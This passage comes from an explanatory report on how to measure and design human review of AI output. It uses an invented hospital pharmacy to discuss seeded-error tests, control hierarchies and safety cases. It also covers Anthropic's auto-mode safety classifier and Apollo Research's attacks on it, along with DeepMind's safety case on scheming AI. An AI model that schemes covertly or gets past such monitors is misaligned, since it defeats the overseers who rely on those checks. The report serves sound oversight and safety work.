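| 1 | 22 seeds | 46 seeds | 473 seeds |
| 2 | 30 seeds | 61 seeds | 628 seeds |

At five seeds a month, the hospital could complete a 29-seed test in six months, but a 299-seed test would take five years. Most organisations therefore cannot use this method to demonstrate a miss rate of 1%, the best HSE thinks a site can achieve for an operator.

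Small tests also fail many good reviewers. A pharmacist who misses only 5% of errors has a 23% chance of catching 29 seeded errors in a row. With 61 seeds and two permitted misses, the chance of passing rises to 41%. The hospital should choose the number of seeds and permitted misses before the test begins. If it restarts the count after every miss, it may eventually get a clean run from a pharmacist who isn't good enough.

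These calculations assume that every seed has the same chance of getting past the reviewer. If three pharmacists each check 20 seeds and miss five, one and none, the overall miss rate is 10%, but patients whose orders go to the first pharmacist may have much less protection. If all 60 seeds are mistakes in the AI's arithmetic, the test also doesn't measure how well the pharmacists catch wrong weights in patients' records. With the earlier mix of errors, they could miss 10% of the seeds but 46% of the real dangerous orders. A hospital that wants credit for both scenarios needs enough seeds for each.

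### Counting the safe orders that people reject

A pharmacist could catch every seeded error by rejecting every order, so the hospital also has to measure how often pharmacists reject safe orders. It can do this by having an expert judge the rejected orders.

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell dangerous orders from safe ones, from their decision threshold, meaning how much evidence they need before they reject an order. The usual measure of sensitivity is

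$$d' = z(\text{share of dangerous orders rejected}) - z(\text{share of safe orders rejected})$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. The table compares two pharmacists who are equally sensitive but have different thresholds.

| | Needs strong evidence to reject | Rejects on weaker evidence |
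|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders rejected | 90% | 99% |
| Safe orders rejected | 1% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Dangerous orders missed each month | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe orders rejected each month | 100 | 999 |

The second pharmacist looks ten times better on a test that contains only seeded errors, but rejects about 900 more safe orders a month to prevent 0.9 overdoses. If one wrongful rejection in 500 harmed a patient as badly as an overdose does, for example by delaying an urgent antibiotic, the extra rejections would cause 1.8 serious injuries a month, twice as many as they prevent. The lower threshold reduces total harm only if fewer than about one wrongful rejection in 1,000 is that harmful. At five minutes each, sorting out 999 wrongful rejections would also take 83 hours of staff time.

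Sensitivity and threshold can change together. The classifier in auto mode has two stages, and Anthropic instructs the first to err on the side of blocking. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 2.9. After the second stage reconsidered the blocked actions, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, a *d*′ of about 3.6. The full system was better at distinguishing dangerous actions from harmless ones, but it let more dangerous actions through because it required stronger evidence to block an action. The 17% comes from 52 real dangerous actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%.

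Anthropic's study of the 1,053 testers doesn't report how often they rejected safe commands, so it can't show whether they failed to recognise the danger or were just reluctant to interrupt their work.

### Re-reviews, incidents and drills

An organisation can also look for real errors that its reviewers missed. In a blind re-review, an expert checks a sample of items without knowing what the reviewer decided. This requires no invented errors, but a random sample is a poor way to find rare ones. The hurried pharmacist lets through eight dangerous orders among nearly 10,000 approvals. A random sample of 500 approvals would contain 0.4 of them on average, and about two-thirds of such samples would contain none. The hospital would do better to sample where errors are likely, such as children's orders for drugs dosed by weight.

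The expert also needs better information than the reviewer had. If the AI's summaries omit the crucial fact for two of the ten dangerous orders, an expert who reads only the summaries will miss those two too. If the pharmacist also misses a tenth of the other eight, the expert will estimate a miss rate of 10%, when the true rate is 28%.

Tracing an incident back through the review can show why the review failed. After an overdose, the hospital can look up who approved the order, how long they took and what was on the screen. But incidents are a poor basis for a miss rate, because not all of them are reported. If pharmacists catch eight dangerous orders and miss four, but the hospital hears about only one of the four, it will calculate a miss rate of one in nine (11%) when the true rate is one in three (33%).

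Anthropic used a version of this method on real coding sessions that its safety software had flagged, with an AI model grading the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved commands themselves and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. We can't calculate a miss probability from these figures because they leave out how many dangerous commands people stopped. People who choose auto mode may also use the tool for different work.

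Timed drills are better suited to compensation barriers, such as the nurse's check for signs of an overdose in the invented example. The clock should start when the first sign appears. The nurse can take up to 90 minutes to respond, but a drill that starts at the bedside would leave out the wait for her next visit and record only 30 minutes. That would make her seem fast enough for a drug that does lasting damage after an hour. The hospital should start drills at random times, including at night, and can use the same table of sample sizes. If the nurses finish in time in all 29 drills, that supports a failure rate of at most 10%.

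### What can spoil a seeded test

Seeds that are too easy make a review look better than it is. Almost any pharmacist would notice a dose 1,000 times too high. The hospital should base its seeds on real errors and near misses, including subtle ones, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. It should also avoid giveaways, such as a made-up patient who appears in every test.

Frequent seeds have a similar effect, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If the hospital puts 60 seeds into one month, its pharmacists will see 70 dangerous orders that month instead of 10. If it spreads them over a year, they will see 15 a month. Frequent seeding may also be a good way to keep people alert, but then it is part of the control, and the hospital can rely on the measured miss rate only while it keeps seeding.

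Reviewers who know that a test is under way may take more care. The hospital can tell pharmacists that it seeds errors without telling them when. Similarly, Anthropic's testers knew that it was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. If managers punish pharmacists for missing seeded errors, the pharmacists will have a reason to warn each other about them. The person who runs the test shouldn't answer to the manager in charge of the review. The PCAOB considers people who test a control less objective if they report to whoever is responsible for it.

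Feedback on missed seeds helps people learn, but those seeds can no longer be used to test them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had missed before, and began to miss about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic's headline figure, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, is a little less convincing because it also includes the attacks that Apollo had shown Anthropic. A hospital should likewise hold back some seeds for testing after the training.

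The worst outcome would be a seeded error that harms someone. If a pharmacist approves a seeded overdose, the cabinet must still block it, and the patient must still get the correct drug on time. Suppose the hospital uses 60 seeds a year and its safeguards fail for one seed in 100. The test would then add 0.6 dangerous orders a year, but the hospital will accept only one a year from all causes. The hospital should block seeded orders in the cabinet's own software, count them out and back in on every shift, and stop testing if one goes missing. It also has to intercept the alert to the doctor when a pharmacist rejects a seed, so that nobody changes a real patient's treatment because of it.

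### When to measure again

A miss rate describes only the period in which it was measured. Auditors face the same limit when they test a control in the summer but must give an opinion on it as of year-end. PCAOB inspectors found audit teams that tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year-end and then only asked whether anything had changed. The PCAOB accepts asking alone if the control is low-risk, the earlier tests were thorough and found no problems, little time has passed and nothing significant has changed. A review of AI output will often fail the last condition, because the supplier may update the model several times a year.

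Results can also change because the people doing the measuring have changed. In *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026), Ho and Flook report that PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2025, compared with 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. One of the firms, EY, credits a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall by chance at one in 14,000. It suggests that the regulator has become more lenient, an explanation it calls speculative. The government had replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. Worldwide, the number of inspected audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022, according to the latest survey of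 audit regulators, reported in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

The hospital could guard against this by keeping a fixed set of old orders and having its experts grade them again each year without seeing the earlier grades. If they call fewer of those orders dangerous than before, a fall in the miss rate may come from the grading.

Several events should lead the hospital to measure the review again:

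- a new version of the AI, or new instructions for it;
- a change to the screen, the dosing rules or the source of the patient data;
- more orders per pharmacist, new staff or different shifts;
- new kinds of patients or drugs;
- a dangerous order that gets past the review;
- a marked change in override rates or review times.

Reviewers can also become less careful when none of these things happens, so the hospital should keep seeding a few errors every month. If it seeds five and the true miss rate is 10%, pharmacists will miss two or more in about one month in 12 by chance. They will miss three or more in fewer than one month in 100, so three misses in a month would justify an immediate investigation.

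## What to change when the review falls short

When a review misses too many errors, the first choice under safety standards is to remove the hazard, and the second is to add equipment that blocks it. Relying on people to notice the hazard is for cases where neither is enough, so retraining the reviewers or telling them to be more careful ranks near the bottom.

### The order of preference

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks risk controls in three levels, which BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains. A manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, so that the dangerous situation can't arise. If that isn't possible, it should add protective measures such as covers, barriers and alarms. If the risk is still too high, it should give users information, including warnings, instructions and training.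 Article 9 of the EU's AI Act follows much the same order, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a safety standard for military systems, lists five options "in order of decreasing effectiveness":

1. Choose a design or material that removes the hazard.
2. Change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe.
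3. Add engineered features or devices, such as ones that interrupt the accident.
4. Add devices that warn people.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

This list is from the 2012 text, which the Air Force updated in *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). For hazards that could kill or seriously injure people, the 2012 text says to avoid relying on the last option alone. It also doesn't allow a hazard to be classified as eliminated because of training or warnings, however extensive.

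The main reason for this order is that the later options need someone to do the right thing every time. Once a hazard is gone, nobody has to remember to guard against it. A device can break, but it doesn't get tired, and engineers can test it. Removing hazards also leaves fewer errors for every later control to catch.

The order is only a rule of thumb, and a badly programmed dose limit could do less good than an attentive pharmacist. Both standards therefore require evidence that the chosen measures work. ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to check that the measures don't create new risks. For example, a dose limit could block an unusually high dose that a patient needed.

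A pharmacist's approval is a procedure, so it belongs at the bottom of the military list. The dispensing cabinet that stays locked until the pharmacist approves an order is an engineered device, but it protects patients only when the pharmacist rejects the unsafe orders.

### What each option does in the pharmacy

Suppose the invented hospital halves the number of dangerous drafts, from ten a month to five. A pharmacist with a miss probability of 0.1 then lets through 0.5 a month instead of 1, and the hurried pharmacist with a miss probability of 0.8 lets through 4 instead of 8. Half as many get through whoever is on duty, provided that their miss probability stays the same.

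How much a change helps depends on which errors it removes. In the earlier example, six of the ten dangerous drafts contain arithmetic errors, and the pharmacist misses a tenth of those. The other four use the wrong patient weight, and the pharmacist misses them all. The hospital could reduce the arithmetic errors by having an ordinary program do most of the multiplication instead of the AI, or reduce the weight errors by connecting the ward's scales to the patient record.

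| Change | Dangerous drafts reaching the pharmacist each month | Dangerous orders reaching patients each month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.6 |
| A program prevents five of the six arithmetic errors | 5 | 4.1 |
| Connected scales prevent all four wrong weights | 6 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1 | 0.1 |

The program halves the number of dangerous drafts but barely helps patients, because the pharmacist was already catching most of those errors. The scales remove fewer errors but help patients far more. A hospital should therefore start with the errors that its reviewers miss.

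Suppose an automatic dose limit, a form of engineered protection, blocks eight of the ten dangerous drafts. The pharmacist would then miss 0.2 a month if the miss probability stayed at 0.1. But it may rise, because a dose limit is good at blocking gross errors, such as a tenfold overdose, which are also the easiest for a pharmacist to see. If the pharmacist was already catching all eight gross errors and one of the two subtle ones, adding the limit raises the miss probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and one dangerous order a month still reaches a patient. The pharmacist may also become less alert, because only about one order in 5,000 is now dangerous. The hospital has to measure the review again, using seeded errors subtle enough to get past the dose limit.

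The limit can also hide a problem with the AI. If a software update doubles the number of gross errors, the limit may block the extra ones without anyone noticing. HSE advises that a protection system should indicate when it has acted. In the pharmacy, someone should count the blocked drafts and ask the supplier about any increase.

A cheaper version of the dose limit would show a warning and let the pharmacist decide. If the warning appears on 1,000 orders a month and eight of these are dangerous, the other 992 warnings are false, and the pharmacist may learn to dismiss them all. HSE says that operators shouldn't get more alarms than they can act on, and that an alarm should go off only for matters that deserve their attention.

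### Limiting the damage

Some measures limit the harm from errors that the review misses. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective article without new data, argues that AI safety depends partly on whether people can contain errors and recover from them. It recommends letting an AI agent carry out low-risk actions by itself, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. Software outside the AI should enforce these permissions, because the error that produces a dangerous action could also lead the AI to classify that action as low-risk.

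A spending limit works in a similar way, but a limit on each payment is not enough. An agent that may spend €500 at a time can lose €100,000 in a day by making 200 payments. A daily limit of €5,000 caps the day's loss at that amount, however the agent divides its spending.

Staged release means trying a new system on a small share of the work first. Suppose a faulty update to the pharmacy's AI causes 50 dangerous drafts a week and the pharmacists miss a tenth of them. If the hospital takes a week to notice, five dangerous orders reach patients, or an average of 0.5 if only a tenth of orders used the update. But if the hospital notices only after its pharmacists have caught nine dangerous drafts, about one will have reached a patient by then, whether that took a day and a half with a full release or two weeks with a staged one. A staged release is therefore most useful if the hospital also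 checks the first orders more closely than usual.

A holding period needs a check too. Delaying a large payment for 24 hours gives the account holder time to object, but if nobody looks at the payment, the money leaves a day later. The invented hospital could hold a child's non-urgent order until a nurse has weighed the child. For an urgent antibiotic, the delay might do more harm than the errors it prevents.

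Making an action reversible gives people longer to find a mistake. An agent can move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them. Drugs are harder to take back, but the pharmacy can send a patient home with three days' supply instead of 30. If someone phones the patient before the next supply and finds that the dose is wrong, the patient will have taken it for three days at most.

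Finally, people need a tested way to stop the system. If an agent makes ten payments a minute and the stop takes half an hour, it will make 300 more payments. A useful test is run on an ordinary working day and shows how long the whole process takes, whether queued payments also stop, and whether staff can do the work by hand in the meantime. Someone also has to notice that the system is failing, which few people did in the heart-sound trial, so the hospital could make the stop automatic. For example, if the dose limit normally blocks eight drafts a month but blocks eight in one day, the software could suspend the AI until a person has investigated.

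### Changing the review itself

After these changes, some errors will still be left for the reviewer. Recent research on helping reviewers catch them has mixed results.

#### Fewer items

The hospital could use software to select the 1,000 most doubtful orders and have pharmacists review only those. Suppose these include seven of the ten dangerous orders, and the extra time per order cuts a hurried pharmacist's probability of missing a dangerous one from 0.8 to 0.1. On average, 0.7 of a dangerous order would get through review, along with the three that nobody reviews, for a total of 3.7 instead of eight. If the pharmacist's miss probability was already 0.1 when reviewing every order, the same change would raise the total from 1 to 3.7. Selecting orders therefore makes sense when reviewers are overloaded, but the unreviewed orders still need another control.

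An AI's own uncertainty can be used to select items for review, but showing reviewers its answers may not help them when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers made people more accurate when the AI was right, but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

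#### Access to the source evidence

The clearest result on giving reviewers access to sources comes from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, as a reviewer. The model checked drafts in which the researchers had planted a wrong figure, such as one with transposed digits or one from another company. It caught none of the errors when it couldn't look anything up in the sources, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each result rests on only 25 defective drafts, so even the perfect score is compatible with a miss probability of up to about 11%. People may check less thoroughly, but they too would struggle to spot a plausible wrong figure without a source to compare it with.

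Giving people more information about what an AI did doesn't necessarily give them evidence they can use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on studies of people using Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web and shows its steps and screenshots. In the first study, 12 people used it to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, one person believed a log entry that three items were in a shopping cart when it held only two.

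The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better, although a study this small could easily fail to detect a moderate gain. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. A hospital that measured only review times would still have called the interface a success.

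#### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help in the heart-sound trial, and newer evidence for it isn't strong either. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 82% when they formed their own opinion first and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference could be due to chance, but those who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so the trial mostly shows how well people use good advice and provides little evidence of how often they catch bad advice.

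In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before they saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students. So participants still abandoned correct answers they had reached alone.

Confidence may explain some of this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers sometimes differed from an AI's. When the answers differed, they switched to the AI's 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Answering first may therefore do little to help an unsure reviewer, and reviewers are likely to be unsure about the hardest errors.

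#### Questions and explanations

An organisation can also have reviewers consider a specific question before approving. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. The researchers warn that combining these with questions about what would happen if a step changed may be ineffective or even harmful. The what-if questions worked less well on their own, yet participants thought they were more helpful. An organisation should therefore test such questions with seeded errors, not just ask staff which ones they like.

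Such prompts don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three such prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that showing an AI's work step by step helped in some situations, such as hard tasks with misleading advice, but not generally. These results favour the pharmacy's redesigned screen, where the calculation is easy to check.

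#### Time and authority to refuse

Reviewers who recognise an error may still let it through. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images and recommended next steps using AI estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI. If a pharmacist noticed nine of ten dangerous orders a month but still approved 19.4% of those nine, about 2.7 would reach patients each month instead of one.

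The study doesn't show why the trainees gave way, but management can remove some likely reasons. Pharmacists need the power to reject an order without asking anyone, and they need to know that an unnecessary rejection won't count against them. If each rejection takes five minutes to sort out, a target for orders per hour in effect penalizes pharmacists for rejecting orders. The hospital can exclude that time from the target and check whether pharmacists who reject more orders get worse appraisals.

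Workload needs a limit as well. At 90 seconds per check, a pharmacist can review at most 40 orders an hour, even without breaks or phone calls. The hospital should set the limit below that and decide in advance whether extra orders will wait or a second pharmacist will help.

A better interface can't fix all of these problems. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and concluded that interface design can support some characteristics of oversight work but not others.

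### What the review costs

A workload limit makes patients wait. If 60 orders arrive in an hour and the only pharmacist can check 40, the other 20 are left at the end of the hour and take another half hour to check. Making pharmacists more suspicious also delays treatment, because they reject more safe orders.

Staff time is easier to price. The pharmacy's 90-second checks take 250 hours a month, which costs €15,000 at an invented rate of €60 an hour. If the pharmacists stop nine of the ten dangerous orders, each one stopped costs about €1,700. Once an automatic limit blocks eight of the ten, the review can stop at most two, at a cost of at least €7,500 each. That may still be a good price for preventing an overdose, but connected scales might prevent more overdoses for the same money.

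#### Less care upstream

A reviewer can also make the people before them less careful. In the earlier example, doctors who would catch four of ten dangerous drafts themselves catch none once they know that a pharmacist will check. In general, a review with miss probability $m$ reduces harm only if

$$m < \frac{\text{dangerous orders that would reach patients without the review}}{\text{dangerous orders that reach the reviewer}}$$

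Here the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. The good pharmacist, at 0.1, is well below it. The hurried pharmacist lets through eight dangerous orders a month, compared with six with no pharmacist, so this review makes patients less safe.

The AI's supplier may relax too, since it has less reason to fix errors that never reach a patient. HSE makes a related point about industrial plants, where failures in ordinary equipment can make accidents more likely by putting more demands on the safety system.

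The size of this effect in real reviews of AI output is uncertain. In one simulation, early-career nurses caught more errors alone than as the first of two checkers, which suggests that the effect can happen. But a second check could also make people more careful, if they dislike having a colleague send their work back. A hospital can test this by planting errors in the drafts before doctors review them, then comparing how many the doctors catch on wards with and without a pharmacist's review. It can also send each rejected order back to the doctor who approved it, and hold the supplier to a limit on dangerous drafts that doesn't depend on how many the pharmacists catch.

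### Keeping a reviewer without claiming credit

Sometimes the right decision is to keep the reviewer and assume that the review prevents nothing. The other controls must then meet the safety target by themselves, as the more reliable dose limit did in the earlier example. The hospital can keep the pharmacist because the law requires a person, or because patients and doctors need someone who can explain a decision and change it.

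The hospital still has to check that the review isn't doing harm. A reviewer who turns safe orders into dangerous ones, or whose presence makes doctors careless, can push the risk above the target even though the calculation includes no benefit from the review. If that happens, the hospital could end the routine approvals and have the pharmacist handle questions and complaints instead. It should also tell doctors and the supplier that they can't count on the pharmacist to catch their errors. It would be unfair to discipline the pharmacist for missing an error the hospital never expected the review to catch.

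If the invented hospital can't meet the target without credit for the review, and has no evidence to support that credit, it needs another control or a narrower use of the AI. Calling the reviewer "accountable" isn't enough. Similarly, BSI says a medical device manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its use (for example, by excluding vulnerable patients) or abandon it when further risk control isn't practicable and the benefits don't outweigh the remaining risk. The hospital could start by stopping use of the AI for children's orders.

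## Recording the review in a safety case

After a hospital decides how much a review is worth, it should write down the figure and its reasons, so that others can challenge them and notice when they stop being true. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for this. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that AI developers could use them as one way to explain their decisions to develop or deploy a system.

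### Claims, arguments and evidence

A common layout for a safety case separates claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence is anything that bears on whether a claim is true, such as test results or maintenance records. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim.

The invented hospital will accept at most one dangerous order a year reaching a patient. To keep the example short, suppose that all ten dangerous drafts a month are arithmetic errors and that the dispensing cabinet has the less reliable dose limit, with a PFD of 0.05. The top-level claim, that the hospital meets its target, then rests on four smaller claims:

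1. The AI writes no more than 120 dangerous drafts a year.
2. The pharmacists miss no more than a stated share of them.
3. The dose limit fails to block no more than one dangerous order in 20.
4. The dose limit is no more likely to fail on the orders that the pharmacists miss than on any others.

The argument is the formula for the frequency of harm, which multiplies the first three numbers. The second claim covers the human review, and seeded tests can provide the evidence for it. The hospital needs the fourth claim to justify multiplying the numbers, but this claim is the easiest to forget because neither the pharmacists nor the cabinet's supplier is responsible for it.

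A defeater can give reason to doubt a claim itself or to doubt that the evidence supports it. If three overdoses reached patients last month, the top-level claim is probably false. If the pharmacists warned each other about the seeded errors, the second claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it.

A safety case can also rely on people implicitly, through an assumption within another claim. If Boeing had stated its assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS as a separate claim, its own 2012 simulator test would have been an obvious defeater.

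### A claim that could turn out to be false

"A pharmacist reviews every order" is a poor claim for a safety case, because it is true even of the pharmacist who approves everything unread. The hospital could replace it with this:

> The hospital claims with 95% confidence that pharmacists using the redesigned screen fail to reject at most 20% of AI-drafted orders in which the AI has multiplied the patient's weight by the dose incorrectly. The claim covers drugs dosed by weight and applies as long as no pharmacist handles more than 30 orders an hour.

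The new claim specifies a scenario, a population of orders, a miss probability, a level of confidence and the operating conditions. If any of these were left out, the hospital could claim more than its evidence supports. Without the scenario, for example, someone could apply the miss probability to allergies, which the pharmacists may be much worse at spotting. Without the population, a manager could apply it to chemotherapy orders, which have different dosing rules.

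The claim should also specify what kind of help the reviewer is expected to provide. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding kinds: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the two together outperform either alone. The hospital claims only the second. Pharmacists who catch 80% of wrong doses may still be unable to run the pharmacy by hand if the AI breaks down on a busy morning.

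### What else to write down

An outsider can't tell from the claim alone whether to believe it. The record should also state

- the safety function, and what the reviewer can see and has the authority to do;
- the time the reviewer needs, the time available and the maximum workload;
- the argument that the review is independent of the AI and of the other controls;
- the credit, its source and the test results;
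- the known defeaters and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with all the controls in place;
- the owner of the record, and the events that cancel the claim.

The source of the credit matters because a miss probability of 0.1 might come from HSE's typical figure, an Omega 20 score or a test of the hospital's own staff. These sources deserve different amounts of trust, but the number alone doesn't show which one was used.

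In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that any doubts ("defeaters") that remain in a finished case need a risk assessment, and that someone has to accept the risk openly, because listing a doubt doesn't resolve it. They also want the case to state what would make it invalid. DeepMind had limited its case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but had not tied that limit to anything measurable. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly recommend that safety cases report measurements over time under realistic working conditions, because a system that is safe at first can drift.

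Barrett and colleagues recommend listing the organisation, rather than named employees, as the author of a safety case, partly because the organisation takes responsibility for the decision and partly because people find criticism of their own work uncomfortable. The record still needs an owner who keeps it current and can suspend the claim. The owner shouldn't be the pharmacist, who would then be blamed for a screen and a workload that other people chose.

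### A sample entry

Suppose the hospital seeds five arithmetic errors a month for a year, and its pharmacists catch 54 of the 60. They missed 10%, so it is tempting to claim a miss probability of 0.1. But to claim "at most 0.1" with 95% confidence, the hospital needs a result that pharmacists with a worse miss probability would achieve less than 5% of the time. If their true miss probability is $p$, the chance that they miss six or fewer of 60 is

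$$\sum_{k=0}^{6} \binom{60}{k} p^k (1-p)^{60-k}$$

| True miss probability | Chance of missing six or fewer of 60 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 61% |
| 0.15 | 18% |
| 0.19 | Just under 5% |
| 0.20 | 3% |

Pharmacists who miss 15% of errors on average would do this well nearly one time in five, so the test can't rule out that rate. It can rule out a miss probability of 0.19 or more, which the hospital rounds up to 0.2 for its claim. The 95% interval went up to 21% because it allowed for mistakes in both directions, while the claim needs only an upper limit. The test would have supported a claim of 0.1 only if the pharmacists had missed at most one of the 60 seeds. A bigger test would not help if their true miss probability is exactly 0.1, because they would have at most a 5% chance of passing however many seeds the hospital used.

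With a miss probability of 0.1, the hospital would meet its target, as 0.6 dangerous orders a year would reach patients. With 0.2, the figure is 1.2, which is too many. The hospital therefore limits the AI to 8,000 orders a month and has doctors write the rest themselves. That reduces the dangerous drafts from 120 to 96 a year and the number reaching patients to 0.96. All the details in this entry are invented.

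| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety function | Stop an order before the patient gets the drug if the AI has multiplied the weight by the dose incorrectly |
| Information | Weight from the patient's record, the hospital's dosing rule, and the drafted dose per kilogram from a separate program |
| Authority | Any pharmacist can reject an order without permission, and a rejection keeps the cabinet locked for that order |
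| Time | A check takes 90 seconds. Three pharmacists have 450 hours a month, or about 200 seconds per order. The cabinet stays locked until they decide |
| Maximum workload | 8,000 orders a month, and 30 an hour for each pharmacist |
| Independence from the error | The pharmacists don't use the AI's summary, and the program that calculates the dose per kilogram is separate from the AI |
| Test results | 54 of 60 seeded errors caught in 12 months. Each pharmacist saw 20 and they missed three, two and one. They rejected 1% of safe orders |
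| Credit and source | Miss probability of at most 0.2 with 95% confidence, a risk reduction factor of 5, from the hospital's own test |
| Not covered | Wrong weights in the patient's record, allergies and drug interactions |
| Defeater 1 (open) | The dose limit may fail more often on the errors that pharmacists miss |
| Defeater 2 (accepted) | With 20 seeds each, the test can't show that every pharmacist meets the claim. One who missed three could really be missing a third |
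| Residual risk | 0.96 dangerous orders a year, if defeater 1 turns out to be unfounded |
| Owner | The head of medication safety, who can suspend the AI and does not manage the pharmacists |
| Events that cancel the claim | A new version of the AI or new instructions for it; a change to the screen or the dosing rules; a new pharmacist; work above the maximum; more than 96 known dangerous drafts in 12 months; three missed seeds in one month; a dangerous order that reaches a patient; 12 months without a new test |

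The hospital shouldn't start based on this entry, because defeater 1 is still open. Even if the hospital tested the dose limit on the six missed errors and it blocked them all, that would be weak evidence, since a limit that failed on 39% of such errors would still block all six about 5% of the time. If the limit fails on one in ten of the orders that pharmacists miss, instead of one in 20, 1.9 dangerous orders a year will reach patients, almost twice the target.

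This defeater is fairly easy to investigate because the limit is software, so fatigue and suspicion can't affect the results. The hospital can write 59 new errors that resemble the six and run them all in an afternoon. If the limit blocks all 59, that supports a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. It will be harder to make the errors as subtle as the ones that fooled the pharmacists.

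An analyst who followed Omega 20 would give this review no credit, so the record should say that the hospital relied on its own measured limit instead of a class.

### An entry that earns no credit

Suppose a second hospital also has 10,000 orders a month, ten of them dangerous. It kept the original screen, which shows only the AI's summary, and spent its money on the more reliable dose limit, which has a PFD of 0.001. Its record could be much shorter.

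| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Approve each order, answer questions from patients and doctors, and correct an order when someone reports a problem |
| Safety function | None claimed |
| Information and authority | The AI's summary. The pharmacist can reject an order without permission |
| Time | 54 seconds available per order. Opening the patient's record and recalculating the dose takes 90 |
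| Independence | Fails, because the AI that writes the draft also writes the summary |
| Credit | None (risk reduction factor of 1) |
| Residual risk | 0.12 dangerous orders a year, from the dose limit alone |
| Possible harm from the review | Pharmacists may turn safe orders into dangerous ones, and doctors may check less carefully. The hospital audits changed orders and tests doctors with seeded errors |
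| Restriction | Nobody may count this review as a safeguard in another safety case |
| Owner | The head of medication safety |
| Events that reopen the entry | A change to the dose limit, evidence that the review does harm, or a new screen and enough time to justify a test |

Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review can be oversight in name only if the reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. This pharmacist has authority but lacks time and evidence. On these figures, the second hospital is still safer than the first, and its case is easier to defend because no part of it depends on how attentive anyone is. The table includes the restriction because a later project team might otherwise see "pharmacist approval" on a diagram and count it as a safety control again.

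### Google DeepMind and the oversight of employees

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need to be as good as the best humans at hiding its actions and have some awareness of its own situation. DeepMind then used tests to argue that the model did not meet these requirements.

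Human oversight supports the first step. DeepMind's premise was that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". It reasoned that ordinary supervision has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. An AI under comparable supervision would therefore need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans to do the same.

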